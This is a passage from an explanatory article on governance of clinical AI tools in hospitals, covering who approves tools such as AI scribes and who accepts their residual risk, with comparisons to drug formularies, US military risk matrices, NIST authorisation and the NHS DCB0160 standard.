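# Who may approve clinical AI tools and accept operational risk in hospitals

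## What it means to approve a tool and to accept its risk

A clinical AI tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to produce output that can affect a patient's care. Some tools monitor a patient's vital signs and test results and alert a nurse when the patient seems to be getting worse. Others, known as AI scribes, draft the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. Even after a hospital tests a tool, trains its staff and adds checks, some chance of harm remains. Someone with the authority to do so must decide whether that remaining risk is worth accepting.

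An imaginary hospital plans to switch on an AI scribe in its outpatient clinics next Monday. The vendor has supplied test results, the IT department is happy with the security, and the doctor who runs the clinics is keen. A safety reviewer has read the list of possible failures and thinks it is complete. *What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients* (Hack, 2026) reports that hospitals in Cleveland already use scribes and say the tools give doctors more time with patients. But during the imaginary hospital's trial, the scribe occasionally wrote down a drug dose that nobody had mentioned. Doctors should spot such errors when they read the draft, and they mostly did.

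The clinic's lead doctor, the safety reviewer, the executive whose budget pays for the scribe, the chief medical officer and the board could each make a case for deciding whether Monday goes ahead, or for leaving the decision to somebody else. Hospitals differ on who decides. For *AI Governance in Health Systems*, Parker, Economou and Silcox talked to American health systems that had set up some oversight of AI. In some, whoever allocated the money had the final say. In others the review group had it, and in others the executives did.

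### Five decisions

Much of the muddle comes from the word "approval", which people use for several decisions at once. Five are worth keeping apart.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software that counts as a medical device. Clearance applies to the product and its stated use, but does not establish whether the tool suits a particular hospital. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) gives the example of software that reads an electrocardiogram and flags patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly for an ultrasound scan. A flagging threshold that works for patients already referred by other doctors may overwhelm the scanning service in primary care, where fewer people have the condition.

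As a hypothetical example, suppose the same software is used in two places, and in both it catches 80% of the people who have the condition and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. Among 10,000 referred patients, of whom 1,000 have the condition, it correctly flags 800 people and wrongly flags 900, so nearly half of those flagged have it. Among 10,000 primary-care patients, of whom 100 have the condition, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 990, so only about one in thirteen of those flagged has it.

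A reviewer who approves a tool's safety documents has checked that they list the ways the tool could cause harm, set out precautions and give evidence that the precautions work. In England, NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), the standard for organisations that put health IT into use, gives this job to a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician. The approval applies only to the documents. A reviewer could approve documents that state, correctly and with good evidence, that an AI scribe will put a wrong dose into a patient's record about once a week, and still think the hospital would be foolish to use it.

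Going ahead with a tool is a separate decision, in which a named person authorises its use and accepts the residual risk. Ngwu argues that vendors may supply documents and updates, but the institution remains responsible for authorising the tool locally and should record which uses it allows, which it prohibits and who owns the tool. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper that draws on meetings with hospital leaders, developers and regulators, calls clear accountability for each tool essential and says that hospitals often lack it.

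Once the scribe is running, a doctor decides many times a day whether to rely on its draft for a particular patient. She reads the draft, makes any corrections and signs it. She knows the patient but cannot see how the scribe is performing in other clinics. The executive who authorised it has figures for the whole service but does not know the patient, so neither can make the other's decision.

Finally, someone may have to stop the tool. The person who notices a fault is often not the person who accepted the risk, and may be far junior to them. In Ngwu's view, oversight works only if someone has both the information and the authority to act. Stopping a tool also carries risks. If a scribe is switched off, doctors can type their notes. But if a deterioration alert is switched off on a ward where nurses have come to depend on it, patients may be worse off than before the hospital bought it.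 This is why Joyce and colleagues want a substitute way of working ready before the tool goes live.

A hospital that treats approving a tool and accepting its risk as one decision can easily end up with nobody accepting the risk. The reviewer assumes the executives weighed it, the executives point to the reviewer's signature, and the doctors assume a tool on the hospital's system must be safe.

### Hazard, severity, likelihood and residual risk

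Accepting a risk requires knowing what it is, and the terms used here come mostly from engineering. ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), the standard that medical device makers use, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once precautions are in place.

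ISO also distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. For the scribe, the hazard is an invented dose in a draft. The hazardous situation begins when a doctor signs the note and a colleague can act on it. The harm is an overdose, or a dose too small to work.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clinics produce 1,000 notes a day and one draft in 500 contains a wrong dose. That makes two wrong doses a day, and if doctors catch nine in ten, one gets into a record every five days on average. Most of these will hurt nobody, because a pharmacist queries the prescription or the patient knows his own tablets. A few might do serious harm. The hospital has to decide whether to accept that risk, given the time the scribe saves.

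The estimate depends heavily on doctors catching nine in ten errors. Joyce and colleagues warn that human review is not foolproof, since people who check AI output can come to trust it too much. If the doctors' catch rate falls to five in ten, a wrong dose enters the records every day, which is five times the risk the hospital accepted, even though the software has not changed. The risk is operational because it depends on how the clinic actually runs, including when doctors are tired and afternoons are overbooked. Whoever accepts it is partly betting on how staff will behave.

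There is also no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels, and it does not cover the decision to use a device in a particular clinical procedure. Many organisations sort risks on a grid of severity against likelihood, called a risk matrix, and use the result to decide how senior the person accepting the risk must be. Somebody still has to decide where the lines on the grid go. Reasonable people will put them in different places, so it matters a good deal who draws them.

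### Who holds authority before AI arrives

An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must meet certain conditions of participation. One of them, 42 CFR 482.12, requires a governing body that is "legally responsible for the conduct of the hospital". In most hospitals this is a board of directors or trustees. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2021), the board appoints a chief executive to manage the hospital and the members of the medical staff, the organised body of doctors and other practitioners allowed to treat patients there.

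The medical staff works under bylaws that the board approves, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2015) makes it responsible for the quality of medical care. The board must hold the medical staff accountable for that quality and consult its head directly about patient care, at least periodically through the year. Medicare's guidance on this rule, reproduced in NAMSS's *Medicare COP Summary* (2020), treats quality of care as part of the conduct for which the board is responsible. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) names the board, the medical staff and the administrators together as responsible and accountable for the hospital's patient safety programme.

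Authority therefore runs from the board down two lines, one through the executives and one through the medical staff. A clinical AI tool tends to involve both. The IT department, which reports to the executives, buys and installs it. Doctors, who answer to the medical staff for the care they give, use it on patients. If a hospital hasn't thought about this, the executives and the medical staff may each assume the other is responsible for the tool.

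A hospital remains responsible for a tool it buys from a vendor. The same Medicare rule makes the board responsible for services in the hospital, whether or not a contractor provides them, and requires it to ensure that contractors work safely and effectively. The hospital must also keep a list of its contracted services. The rule doesn't mention software, so its wording leaves unclear whether a scribe that runs on a vendor's servers counts as a contracted service, though it closely resembles one.

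No board can evaluate every product itself. For drugs, hospitals have long delegated this work through a formulary system. A formulary is the list of drugs that a hospital's prescribers may ordinarily use and the policies for using them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires the medical staff to establish a formulary system. A committee of doctors, pharmacists, nurses and administrators, usually called the pharmacy and therapeutics committee, runs it.

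*ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Leber and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a committee should work. Members should weigh the published evidence, treat a manufacturer's dossier with great caution, and declare their financial interests. Some hospitals keep people with conflicts off the committee, and others let them speak but not vote. Requests to add a drug must come from a clinician, never a vendor. The committee reports to the leaders of the medical staff, who give final approval to policies on the use of medicines.

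At UCSF Health in San Francisco, the pharmacy and therapeutics committee operates under the Executive Medical Board. The *UCSF Pharmacy & Therapeutics Committee Charter* lets the committee approve a drug, refuse it, or restrict it to particular prescribers, diagnoses or areas of the hospital. Any use beyond those restrictions counts as use of a drug that is not on the hospital's approved list. The committee typically reviews a new drug 6 to 12 months after adding it.

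Four of the five decisions are easy to see with drugs. The FDA approves a drug for sale, the hospital's committee adds it to the formulary, a doctor prescribes it for one patient, and the committee can later remove it. Doctors are used to the idea that FDA approval doesn't put a drug on the formulary, and that being on the formulary doesn't make it right for a particular patient. A hospital could treat its AI scribe the same way. The restricted category looks especially useful. For example, the hospital could limit the scribe to outpatient clinics and exclude any where doctors prescribe chemotherapy.

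### Where clinical AI departs from the drug model

Unlike a pill, software may change after a hospital approves it. Joyce and colleagues note that frequent updates can alter a tool's risks, and they want hospitals to make vendors point out any version change that could affect safety. Ngwu would have the hospital reassess a tool, in proportion to the change, after a new version, a new device that feeds it data, or a shift in the kind of patients it is used for. The last two can happen without any action by the vendor. A tool can also enter a hospital without a go-live decision because, as Parker and colleagues found, hospitals struggle to notice when a vendor adds AI to software they already own.

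A deterioration alert that misjudges a certain kind of patient also does so on every ward it covers, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake does so only in her own clinic, where a colleague may well see it differently. According to Joyce and colleagues, models trained on skewed historical data may underestimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in non-white patients, who then trigger fewer alerts and get help later. The average error rate can look tolerable even when most of the errors affect one group of patients. Such a fault is also hard to catch on the ward, because nurses have nothing to report when an alert fails to fire.

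For many tools, the first of the five decisions never happens. The FDA regulates software that qualifies as a medical device, including some tools that advise on clinical decisions. Joyce and colleagues write that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and sometimes outside any federal regulation. An AI scribe may well be one of these tools. The hospital's own review is then the first check by anyone other than the seller, and a committee used to judging drugs that the FDA has already examined may not realise how much more its own review matters here.

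Patients rarely know that a tool played any part in their care. This removes a safeguard that hospitals may rely on more than they realise, because patients and their families are often the first to notice harm. A patient can see that a tablet is the wrong colour, but has no reason to suspect software when an alert fails to fire, and any complaint will probably describe a slow response by the nurses. Even staff do not always know which parts of their system use AI.

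### High-reliability organisations

All of this makes it likely that the people who accept a tool's risk will be poorly placed to see it go wrong. Other kinds of dangerous work have the same difficulty, and hospitals have borrowed from them the idea of a high-reliability organisation, one that does hazardous work with far fewer accidents than its hazards would suggest. The term describes how organisations in high-risk fields such as aviation and nuclear power achieve safety. Vogus, Lee and Mossburg (2025), in *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety*, set out five principles:

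- **Preoccupation with failure:** staff keep looking for new threats, and a long run without accidents does not reassure them.
- **Reluctance to simplify:** they look for underlying causes and distrust the first explanation that fits.
- **Sensitivity to operations:** they pay attention to the working conditions around a task as well as the task itself.
- **Commitment to resilience:** they expect surprises and try to respond before a problem causes harm.
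- **Deference to expertise:** they recognise that the person closest to a threat may understand it better than the person of highest rank.

Deference to expertise is the principle of high-reliability organisations that relates most directly to authority. A clinic nurse who has seen a tool produce three made-up doses in a week knows something the board and the vendor don't, and a high-reliability organisation would take that knowledge seriously despite her rank.

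Some evidence suggests that the principles help in hospitals. Vogus and colleagues cite a study in which a one-point rise on a seven-point scale of high-reliability practice was associated with 25% fewer medication errors and 37% fewer patient falls. This is a correlation, and well-run wards may simply do better on both. Deference to expertise seems to be one of the harder principles for hospitals to adopt. In interviews at a Canadian children's hospital, most people could point to safety measures that put the first three principles into practice, but resilience and deference to expertise had been implemented less fully. The programme's measures were often aimed at nurses, and the hospital implemented the programme only piecemeal because of its existing hierarchy.

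## How the size of a risk decides who may accept it

Organisations that grade risks on a matrix usually let the people running the work accept small risks and require someone more senior to accept larger ones. The American armed forces have unusually detailed rules for this, covering trucks, aircraft and software, so they are a useful example of how the approach works and where it goes wrong.

### From hazard to signature

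*MIL-STD-882E* (2012) is the US Department of Defense's standard for finding the hazards in a system, reducing them and managing whatever remains. It defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation". This definition is a little circular, but it accurately treats acceptance as a person's decision. The risk's score only determines who has the authority to make that decision.

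Engineers first rate how bad the harm could be. A catastrophic hazard could kill somebody or leave them totally and permanently disabled. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal means that somebody could lose at least a day's work, and negligible means anything milder. (The standard has thresholds for money and environmental damage too.)

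Next the engineers rate how likely the harm is over the life of one item, such as one truck. Frequent harm happens often in that time, probable harm several times, and occasional harm at some point. Remote harm is unlikely but possible. Improbable harm is so unlikely that they may assume it won't happen.

They then read the risk level off a grid, which a 2012 briefing from NDIA, an association for the American defence industry, reproduces:

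| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill someone never falls below medium, however rare it is, unless the engineers remove it altogether.

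The higher the risk, the more senior the official who may accept it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), the programme manager, who runs the project to develop and buy the system, may accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related projects. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who oversees buying for a whole service such as the Army, or to the acquisition executive for the entire department. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007), high risks went to an Assistant Secretary, a civilian appointed by the President.

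All of this has to happen before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, including in trials. According to an NDIA briefing on the policy, one hazard may need several acceptances, for different events, if the risk has increased in between. Each acceptance covers only a specific configuration, use and environment. By that reasoning, an executive who accepts the risk of an AI scribe for a three-month trial in two clinics has not accepted it for the whole hospital. The acceptance would also lapse when the vendor replaces the underlying language model.

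The standard relies on a separate instruction to specify who accepts risks. In 2012 this was DoDI 5000.02, and a briefing by the U.S. Air Force (2015) quotes the same three levels from it. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry for the current edition, shows that the standard now refers more loosely to the "5000 series" of instructions. DoDI 5000.88 sets the levels today. In September 2026, *DoW Instructions*, the official list of the renamed Department of War, still dated that instruction 2020 and showed no amendments.

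Job titles change faster than the instructions that use them. According to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the Air Force renamed all its programme executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" on 4 July 2026. The instruction still uses the old title. A hospital that names posts in its risk policy will have the same problem every time it reorganises.

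### When "occasional" becomes "remote"

Suppose the loading ramp on a new army truck can drop without warning and crush a soldier's hand. Losing the use of a hand is a permanent partial disability, so the hazard's severity is "critical". The engineers expect this to happen at some point in a truck's life, so they rate its probability "occasional". On the grid, that combination is a "serious" risk. A programme executive officer has to accept it, and a representative of the soldiers who will use the truck has to agree first.

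Then somebody on the team points out that the ramp has a latch, and after some discussion they change the likelihood to "remote". The grid now rates the risk as medium, which moves the decision down a level. The programme manager can accept the risk that afternoon and no longer needs the soldiers' representative to agree.

An appendix to the standard gives example figures for these words. "Occasional" means a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and "remote" means a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. So the executive officer decides whether to accept a ramp with a 1 in 900 chance of crushing a hand, but the manager decides if the chance is 1 in 1,100. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks, those chances work out to about 1.1 and 0.9 crushed hands.

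No realistic test could tell those two ramps apart. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a thousand, engineers would have to watch about 3,000 trucks through their whole working lives and see no accidents. (If the chance were exactly one in a thousand, the probability of seeing none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%.) The choice of word is therefore mostly a judgement.

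The Department of Defense gives the job of assessing hazards and documenting risk acceptances to the lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager. The manager is responsible for cost, schedule and performance. A serious rating means taking the problem to a senior official, getting agreement from the users' side, and quite possibly losing a month. This can affect the rating even if nobody lies, because an engineer who could defend either of two ratings may choose the one the manager would prefer.

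Some programmes must have independent technical risk assessments. Under the same instruction, the assessors should come from outside the programme office and outside the chain of command between that office and the official who decides whether the programme goes ahead. The paragraphs on system safety contain no equivalent rule about who grades the hazards.

There are some checks on people who might grade a risk down to keep the authority to accept it. Managers must report the state of their risks and their acceptance decisions at technical reviews, where another engineer may well question a probability rating of "remote" that suits the manager. A programme that wants to replace the standard's definitions or grid with its own needs formal approval under its service's policy. It is hard to know how often people grade risks down for this reason, because an understated hazard looks the same on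 paper as one that was always small.

A whole organisation can also relabel its risks. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP* contains local rules for AEDC, a centre that tests engines and aircraft. It gives the label "medium" to risks that the military standard grades as serious, and the head of a group or division may accept them without consulting anyone outside the centre. The standard's medium and low risks both become "low". This may be sensible for a centre that runs its own test equipment, and the centre has to review such risks every two years or whenever the system changes. But a manager who arrives from elsewhere and hears "medium" will think the risk is smaller than it is.

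The same pressure would exist in a hospital, because the person who grades the AI scribe's risks probably works with, or for, the doctor who wants to start using it soon.

### What the grid gets wrong

Even when staff grade risks honestly, a risk matrix can send the wrong ones to senior managers. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes fewer than one in ten. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. He also showed that when common harms are mild and rare ones severe, as they often are in a hospital, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

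The military grid can produce this kind of reversal. A hazard with a 1 in 900,000 chance of killing someone over an item's life is catastrophic and remote, so its risk is rated serious and goes to the executive officer. The truck ramp, with its 1 in 1,100 chance of crushing a hand, is critical and remote, so its risk is rated medium and stays with the manager. The ramp is about 800 times as likely to hurt somebody, so the smaller risk has gone to the more senior person unless a death is at least 800 times as bad as a crushed hand.

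In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2013), Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined how the oil and gas industry uses risk matrices. They showed that a matrix's ranking of risks can depend on arbitrary design choices, such as whether the scores run upwards or downwards.

People who defend matrices usually reply that they are quick, that both engineers and nurses can use them, and that they give everyone the same terms for discussing harm. That seems right, and Cox himself worked out design rules under which a matrix can at least separate the largest risks from the smallest. But when a hospital uses a matrix to assign authority, the lines between the cells decide who may accept a risk, and a matrix is least reliable near those lines. A hospital could reduce this problem fairly easily by sending any risk near a line to the higher level, or by sending any risk that might kill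 a patient to an executive, however unlikely it is.

Nobody has a good way of estimating how often software will fail in a new setting, so the military standard sets probability aside at first. Engineers instead rate the severity of the possible harm and the software's degree of control, which ranges from acting on its own to only informing a person's decision. The worse the harm and the greater the control, the more analysis and testing the software needs. If the developers don't do that work, the programme must record a higher risk, and a more senior official may then have to decide whether to accept it.

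This approach would suit clinical AI tools rather well, because a hospital may know little about how often an AI scribe's notes will include a dose nobody mentioned, but it does know whether a doctor has to sign each note. A tool that drafts notes for signature would rank below one that changes the rate of a drip by itself, although this assumes that the doctor reads the note.

### Whether the people at risk must agree

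The user representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. This representative is a command or agency that speaks for the people who will use the system. For a trial, it is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed. The Department of Defense requires the representative to be at a peer level to the person accepting the risk, which is sensible because a captain would rarely refuse a general. The instruction's paragraph on risk acceptance does not cover what happens if the representative refuses.

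NASA's rule is stricter. Under its risk management requirements, NPR 8000.4, when a decision leaves some risk to human safety, the responsible manager accepts the risk, but a technical authority must concur that it is acceptable. The technical authority is a specialist in engineering, safety or health who does not report to the programme. The people who will bear the risk must also consent to it, either themselves or through an official spokesperson and their supervisors.

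Neither rule fits hospitals well. The soldiers who use the Army truck are also the ones whose hands the ramp may crush, but when a doctor uses the scribe, the patient may get the wrong dose. A hospital that copied the military rule word for word would ask the users, who gain an hour a day from the tool and bear little of the physical risk. The military definition for trials is more helpful because it refers to whoever is responsible for the people exposed. That might be a chief nurse or medical director, and either would be senior enough. But they also worry about waiting lists and budgets, so they would not represent only the patients' interests.

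A hospital can more or less leave the decision about an AI scribe to each patient, because the doctor asks before switching on the microphone and the patient can say no. Individual consent is much harder for an alert that monitors every bed on a ward. A patient who refused might get less monitoring than her neighbours, and somebody arriving with sepsis is in no condition to weigh error rates. For tools like that, someone has to decide on behalf of patients as a group.

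The NHS already has patient safety partners, who are patients, carers and other members of the public whom hospitals recruit to work on safety, often on committees. They have no departmental budget to protect. But one volunteer among executives is hardly a peer in the military sense, and may not feel able to object to something everyone else wants.

The American rules for research on human subjects offer a stricter model. Each ethics committee must include someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the institution. The committee can reject a study, and hospital executives cannot overrule it. A hospital could adopt part of this model by giving two or three trained patient representatives a formal vote on its more serious AI risks and requiring any executive who overrides them to explain why in writing. No representative can really consent for somebody else,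 and patients disagree about how much risk is worth a shorter wait, but these objections apply even more strongly to the executives who decide for patients now.

### The decision an official may not delegate

American federal agencies face a similar choice when they put a computer system into use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out the procedure in SP 800-37, its *Risk Management Framework*, last revised in 2018. Each system needs an authorising official, a senior person who takes responsibility for running it and accepts the security and privacy risk. The official usually controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it, and must be a government employee, so a contractor cannot accept the risk on the agency's behalf.

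The official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessors' findings, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The official can then refuse the system or authorise it, usually with conditions or an end date. NIST also lets this official decide how independent the assessors must be, which gives the person who carries the risk some control over the quality of the evidence. In the military scheme, by contrast, the lead engineer who grades a hazard works for the manager who may have the authority to accept it.

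Authorising officials may appoint a representative to do nearly all of their work, such as running meetings, following up on paperwork and negotiating with the system's owner. They may not delegate the authorisation decision or the signing of the document that records it.

When a named official must sign, it is always clear who accepted the risk. But an official who signs forty times a year may read little beyond the summary, in which case the staff have made the decision. The military rule partly avoids this by letting programme managers decide smaller matters, so that fewer papers reach senior officials. An agency can get a similar effect by appointing more authorising officials, though each must still be senior enough to answer for the system.

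An AI scribe in a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital would need this kind of signed authorisation, because the hospital is part of the federal government. The authorisation would cover protection against outside intrusion and patients' privacy. Someone else would have to decide whether the hospital should accept an occasional invented dose, because that is a clinical question.

### Scores on hospital risk registers

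English hospitals have their own version of all this. NHS trusts, the public bodies that run them, keep risk registers, which list each risk with an owner, a score and the actions planned. Many trusts base their scores on a grid that the National Patient Safety Agency, a former NHS body, published in *A Risk Matrix for Risk Managers* (2008). Staff rate the consequence from 1 to 5 and the likelihood from 1 to 5, and multiply the two. A score of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 is moderate, 8 to 12 is high, and 15 to 25 is extreme. (The gaps are there because no two ratings multiply to 7, 13 or 14.)

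Each trust decides who deals with which scores, so a score that stays on the ward in one hospital may reach a director in another. In a common arrangement, a ward or department keeps risks that score up to 6, and its division handles those that score from 8 to 12. Risks that score 15 or more go to the executives and onto a register that the board sees.

Multiplying the ratings can also give a minor harm a higher score than a serious one. The agency's guide rates likelihood by rough frequency: 4 for harm at least once a week, 2 for harm at least once a year, and 1 for harm that nobody expects for years. In the earlier example, the imaginary hospital's scribe put one wrong dose into the records every five working days. Suppose each wrong dose brings a patient back for an extra blood test, and one in forty leads to a longer hospital stay. The blood tests are a minor consequence and happen weekly,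 so they score 2 × 4 = 8, and the division takes the risk. The longer stays are a moderate consequence and happen about once a year, so they score 3 × 2 = 6, and the department keeps the risk. A death that nobody expects for years would score 5 × 1 = 5, lower than the blood tests.

The person who fills in the form can therefore choose the level at which the decision is made by choosing which harm to record. The truck engineers changed a rating, but this person would not need to. A sensible policy would require staff to score each plausible harm separately and use the highest score, though the example shows that the highest score may not belong to the worst harm.

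Thresholds like these also tend not to specify whether a level may accept a risk or only manage it. A rule that "divisions manage risks scoring 8 to 12" could mean that a division may decide to live with such a risk, or that it must keep working to reduce the risk and only an executive may decide to stop. The agency's guide treats these as separate matters, with the score helping a trust decide both at what level to manage a risk and whether to accept it.

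If a trust settles who reviews a risk but not who may accept it, the risk can stay at a score of 12 for years. The division reviews it every quarter, notes that the actions are in progress, and keeps using the tool. In practice the hospital has accepted the risk, but no one ever decided to. Reporting an extreme risk to the board ensures that the directors know about it, but doesn't show that they have accepted it unless the minutes record that decision.

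A clearer policy would set two limits for each level, one for the risks it manages and one for the risks it may accept. A ward manager might manage any risk that arises on the ward but accept only low ones, while a division could accept moderate risks for up to a year. Someone would also need to review the registers together, because small risks can add up across departments. For health IT in England, a national standard already requires executives to accept the risk and a clinical safety officer to approve the safety case. A division that scores its new scribe at 6 therefore cannot treat that score as permission to start using it.

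## England: executives accept the risk and a clinical safety officer approves the safety case

England has two national standards for the safety of health IT. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that put it into use. NHS England published the current version of DCB0160 in June 2018 and extended it to cover medical devices, so an AI tool can fall under it whether or not it counts as one. Both standards are older than AI scribes, but they divide authority fairly clearly, and most problems come from how trusts apply them.

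### Who signs what

Requirement 2.2.2 of DCB0160 says "top management" must authorise the deployment and accept any residual clinical risk on behalf of the organisation. Top management means the person or group who directs and controls the organisation and has overall accountability for the system. The definition doesn't name a post, but in a hospital it would naturally mean the chief executive, another executive director or the board. Top management must also provide enough staff and money for the safety work and nominate a clinical safety officer.

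The officer must approve three documents. The risk management plan sets out how the hospital will identify and judge risks. The hazard log is a running list of the ways the system could hurt a patient, with a score and precautions for each, and the officer must approve every version. The safety case report summarises the argument that the system is safe enough and the evidence for it. The hospital may write several of these reports over a system's life, and the officer must approve each one.

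The officer's approval of all three does not authorise anything, but if the officer refuses, the executives have no approved safety case and would be openly departing from the standard if they went ahead. A refusal can stop them only if the officer is willing to annoy senior people and the executives care about complying with the standard.

### One tool, from its maker to an ambulance service

Emergency call handlers fail to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute's delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by about 10%. The Danish company Corti makes an AI tool that listens to emergency calls and alerts the handler when the conversation suggests a cardiac arrest. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for building a safety case for using the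 tool in the Welsh Ambulance Service, but reports no results. Two Corti employees co-wrote the paper.

If an English ambulance trust wanted to buy the same tool, Corti would first need a safety case under DCB0129, which could serve all its English customers. The trust would be covered by DCB0160, which applies to ambulance trusts as well as hospitals. Corti's safety case would cover hazards in the product itself, such as a missed cardiac arrest or a false alarm. Its evidence might include a Danish study of past calls, in which the tool recognised arrests faster and more accurately than human handlers did. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation considering a product can ask for the safety documents and should get them.

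Corti can't take some precautions itself, such as training the trust's call handlers or making sure that one of them decides what to do about each alert. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that the manufacturer must tell the buyer which precautions it is passing on, and that the buyer must then assess and implement them. The trust may miss these precautions if nobody there reads the manufacturer's list.

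The trust then needs its own safety case, because even a good tool may not improve a service. In a later Danish trial on live calls, the tool again recognised arrests better than the handlers, but its alerts did not significantly improve the handlers' performance. Sujan and colleagues suggest that frequent false alarms may have made the handlers lose confidence in the tool, or that the handlers may already have been so good that there was little room for improvement. Testing the software alone could not have revealed either cause.

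The tool also has to understand local callers. In 2022 Corti had trained it on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. In Wales it would have to understand Welsh, and there are few emergency calls in Welsh to train it on. An English trust would need to ask how well it handles strong regional accents and frightened callers speaking a second language.

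Sujan and colleagues planned to start with hazards across the whole service and turn them into specific requirements for the software and its screen. They would then test the software in a simulated control room, measuring how long handlers took to recognise an arrest and act, and how heavy they found the workload. The English trust's clinical safety officer might reasonably want something similar before approving the safety case report.

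Once the clinical safety officer approves the report, the executives decide whether to accept the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trust takes 4,000 cardiac arrest calls a year and its handlers miss 1,000 of them. In its safety case, the trust estimates that the tool will help handlers catch 200 of those. It also estimates that some handlers will come to rely on the tool and, when it gives no alert, miss 40 arrests they would have caught without it. The officer can check that the trust worked out both figures honestly and took the precautions it promised, but the executives have to decide whether catching the 200 justifies the risk to the 40. The Danish trial gives them a further reason to hesitate, because the tool could help catch far fewer than 200, perhaps almost none, while handlers still miss the 40.

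Sujan and colleagues point out that developers and regulators usually negotiate what counts as acceptably safe. They suggest that a safety case should have the more modest aim of making the risk explicit. This suits the English division of work fairly well, because the clinical safety officer can make sure the executives see the risk, and the executives have to answer for accepting it.

### When a committee accepts the risk

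Rotherham Doncaster and South Humber (RDaSH) is an NHS mental health and community services trust. Under its policy, the "chief executive or director of health informatics" authorises a system and accepts the residual risk, and this happens "at information governance". The trust's information governance group also approves the safety case. Groups with this name mostly deal with confidentiality, data protection and records.

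Before approval, a clinical safety officer runs a minuted workshop where clinical and IT staff look for hazards. The risks they find go onto the trust's risk register, where somebody must review each one at least once a year, and the quality committee receives reports on them. If the staff decide a system has no bearing on safety, they record the decision and the officer emails the responsible director. The policy also applies to updates, so a new version of an AI scribe should go through the process again.

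Moving the decision to accept risk into a meeting has advantages. An executive reading a forty-page report alone may not know what to ask, whereas in a meeting a ward manager can mention that nobody on the night shift is available to do a check the safety case relies on. A group that sees every tool may also notice that several of them depend on the same overworked pharmacist to catch their mistakes. And with colleagues present, an executive will find it harder to approve a favourite project without scrutiny.

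The main drawback of group approval is that there may be nobody who feels they made the decision. If the chair asks for objections and there are none, the minutes will probably record that the group approved the safety case. Someone reading them after an accident couldn't tell whether the director had accepted the risk, or had even been there. The agenda can make this worse, because a single item can easily merge two decisions that DCB0160 separates. Under an item headed "safety case for approval", people may confirm that the document is complete without discussing whether the trust should run the risk.

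DCB0160 lets a group accept risk, but only if that group directs and controls the organisation. A trust board clearly qualifies. An information governance group hardly does, so acceptance at RDaSH is probably sound only when the chief executive or the director personally accepts the risk and the minutes record it. Allowing either of them to accept it is also awkward, because each could believe the other had done so.

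It also matters which director accepts the risk. RDaSH lists its clinical safety officers in the same team as the director of health informatics, and they presumably work for the director. The person who accepts the risk may therefore run the department that installs the system and manage the people who approve the safety case. The American military grades its hazards under a similar arrangement. A medical director or chief nurse would be less involved in the project and would know more about the harm but less about the software.

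In *Aligning vision and reality*, an article about AI regulation, the Health Innovation Network argued that the biggest risk is poorly defined responsibility, rather than shared responsibility itself. That seems right for committees. RDaSH could keep its meeting with little loss if the minutes named the person who accepted the risk and described the residual risk in words. An end date for the acceptance would also help, because someone would then have to review the risk again.

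A committee can only consider the tools that reach it. BSMHFT's *Clinical Safety of Health IT Systems Policy* (2023) requires the Birmingham and Solihull mental health trust to check whether a system falls within the policy before buying it. Checking before purchase is sensible because executives will find it much harder to refuse the risk once the trust has signed a three-year contract.

### Most tools have no safety case on record

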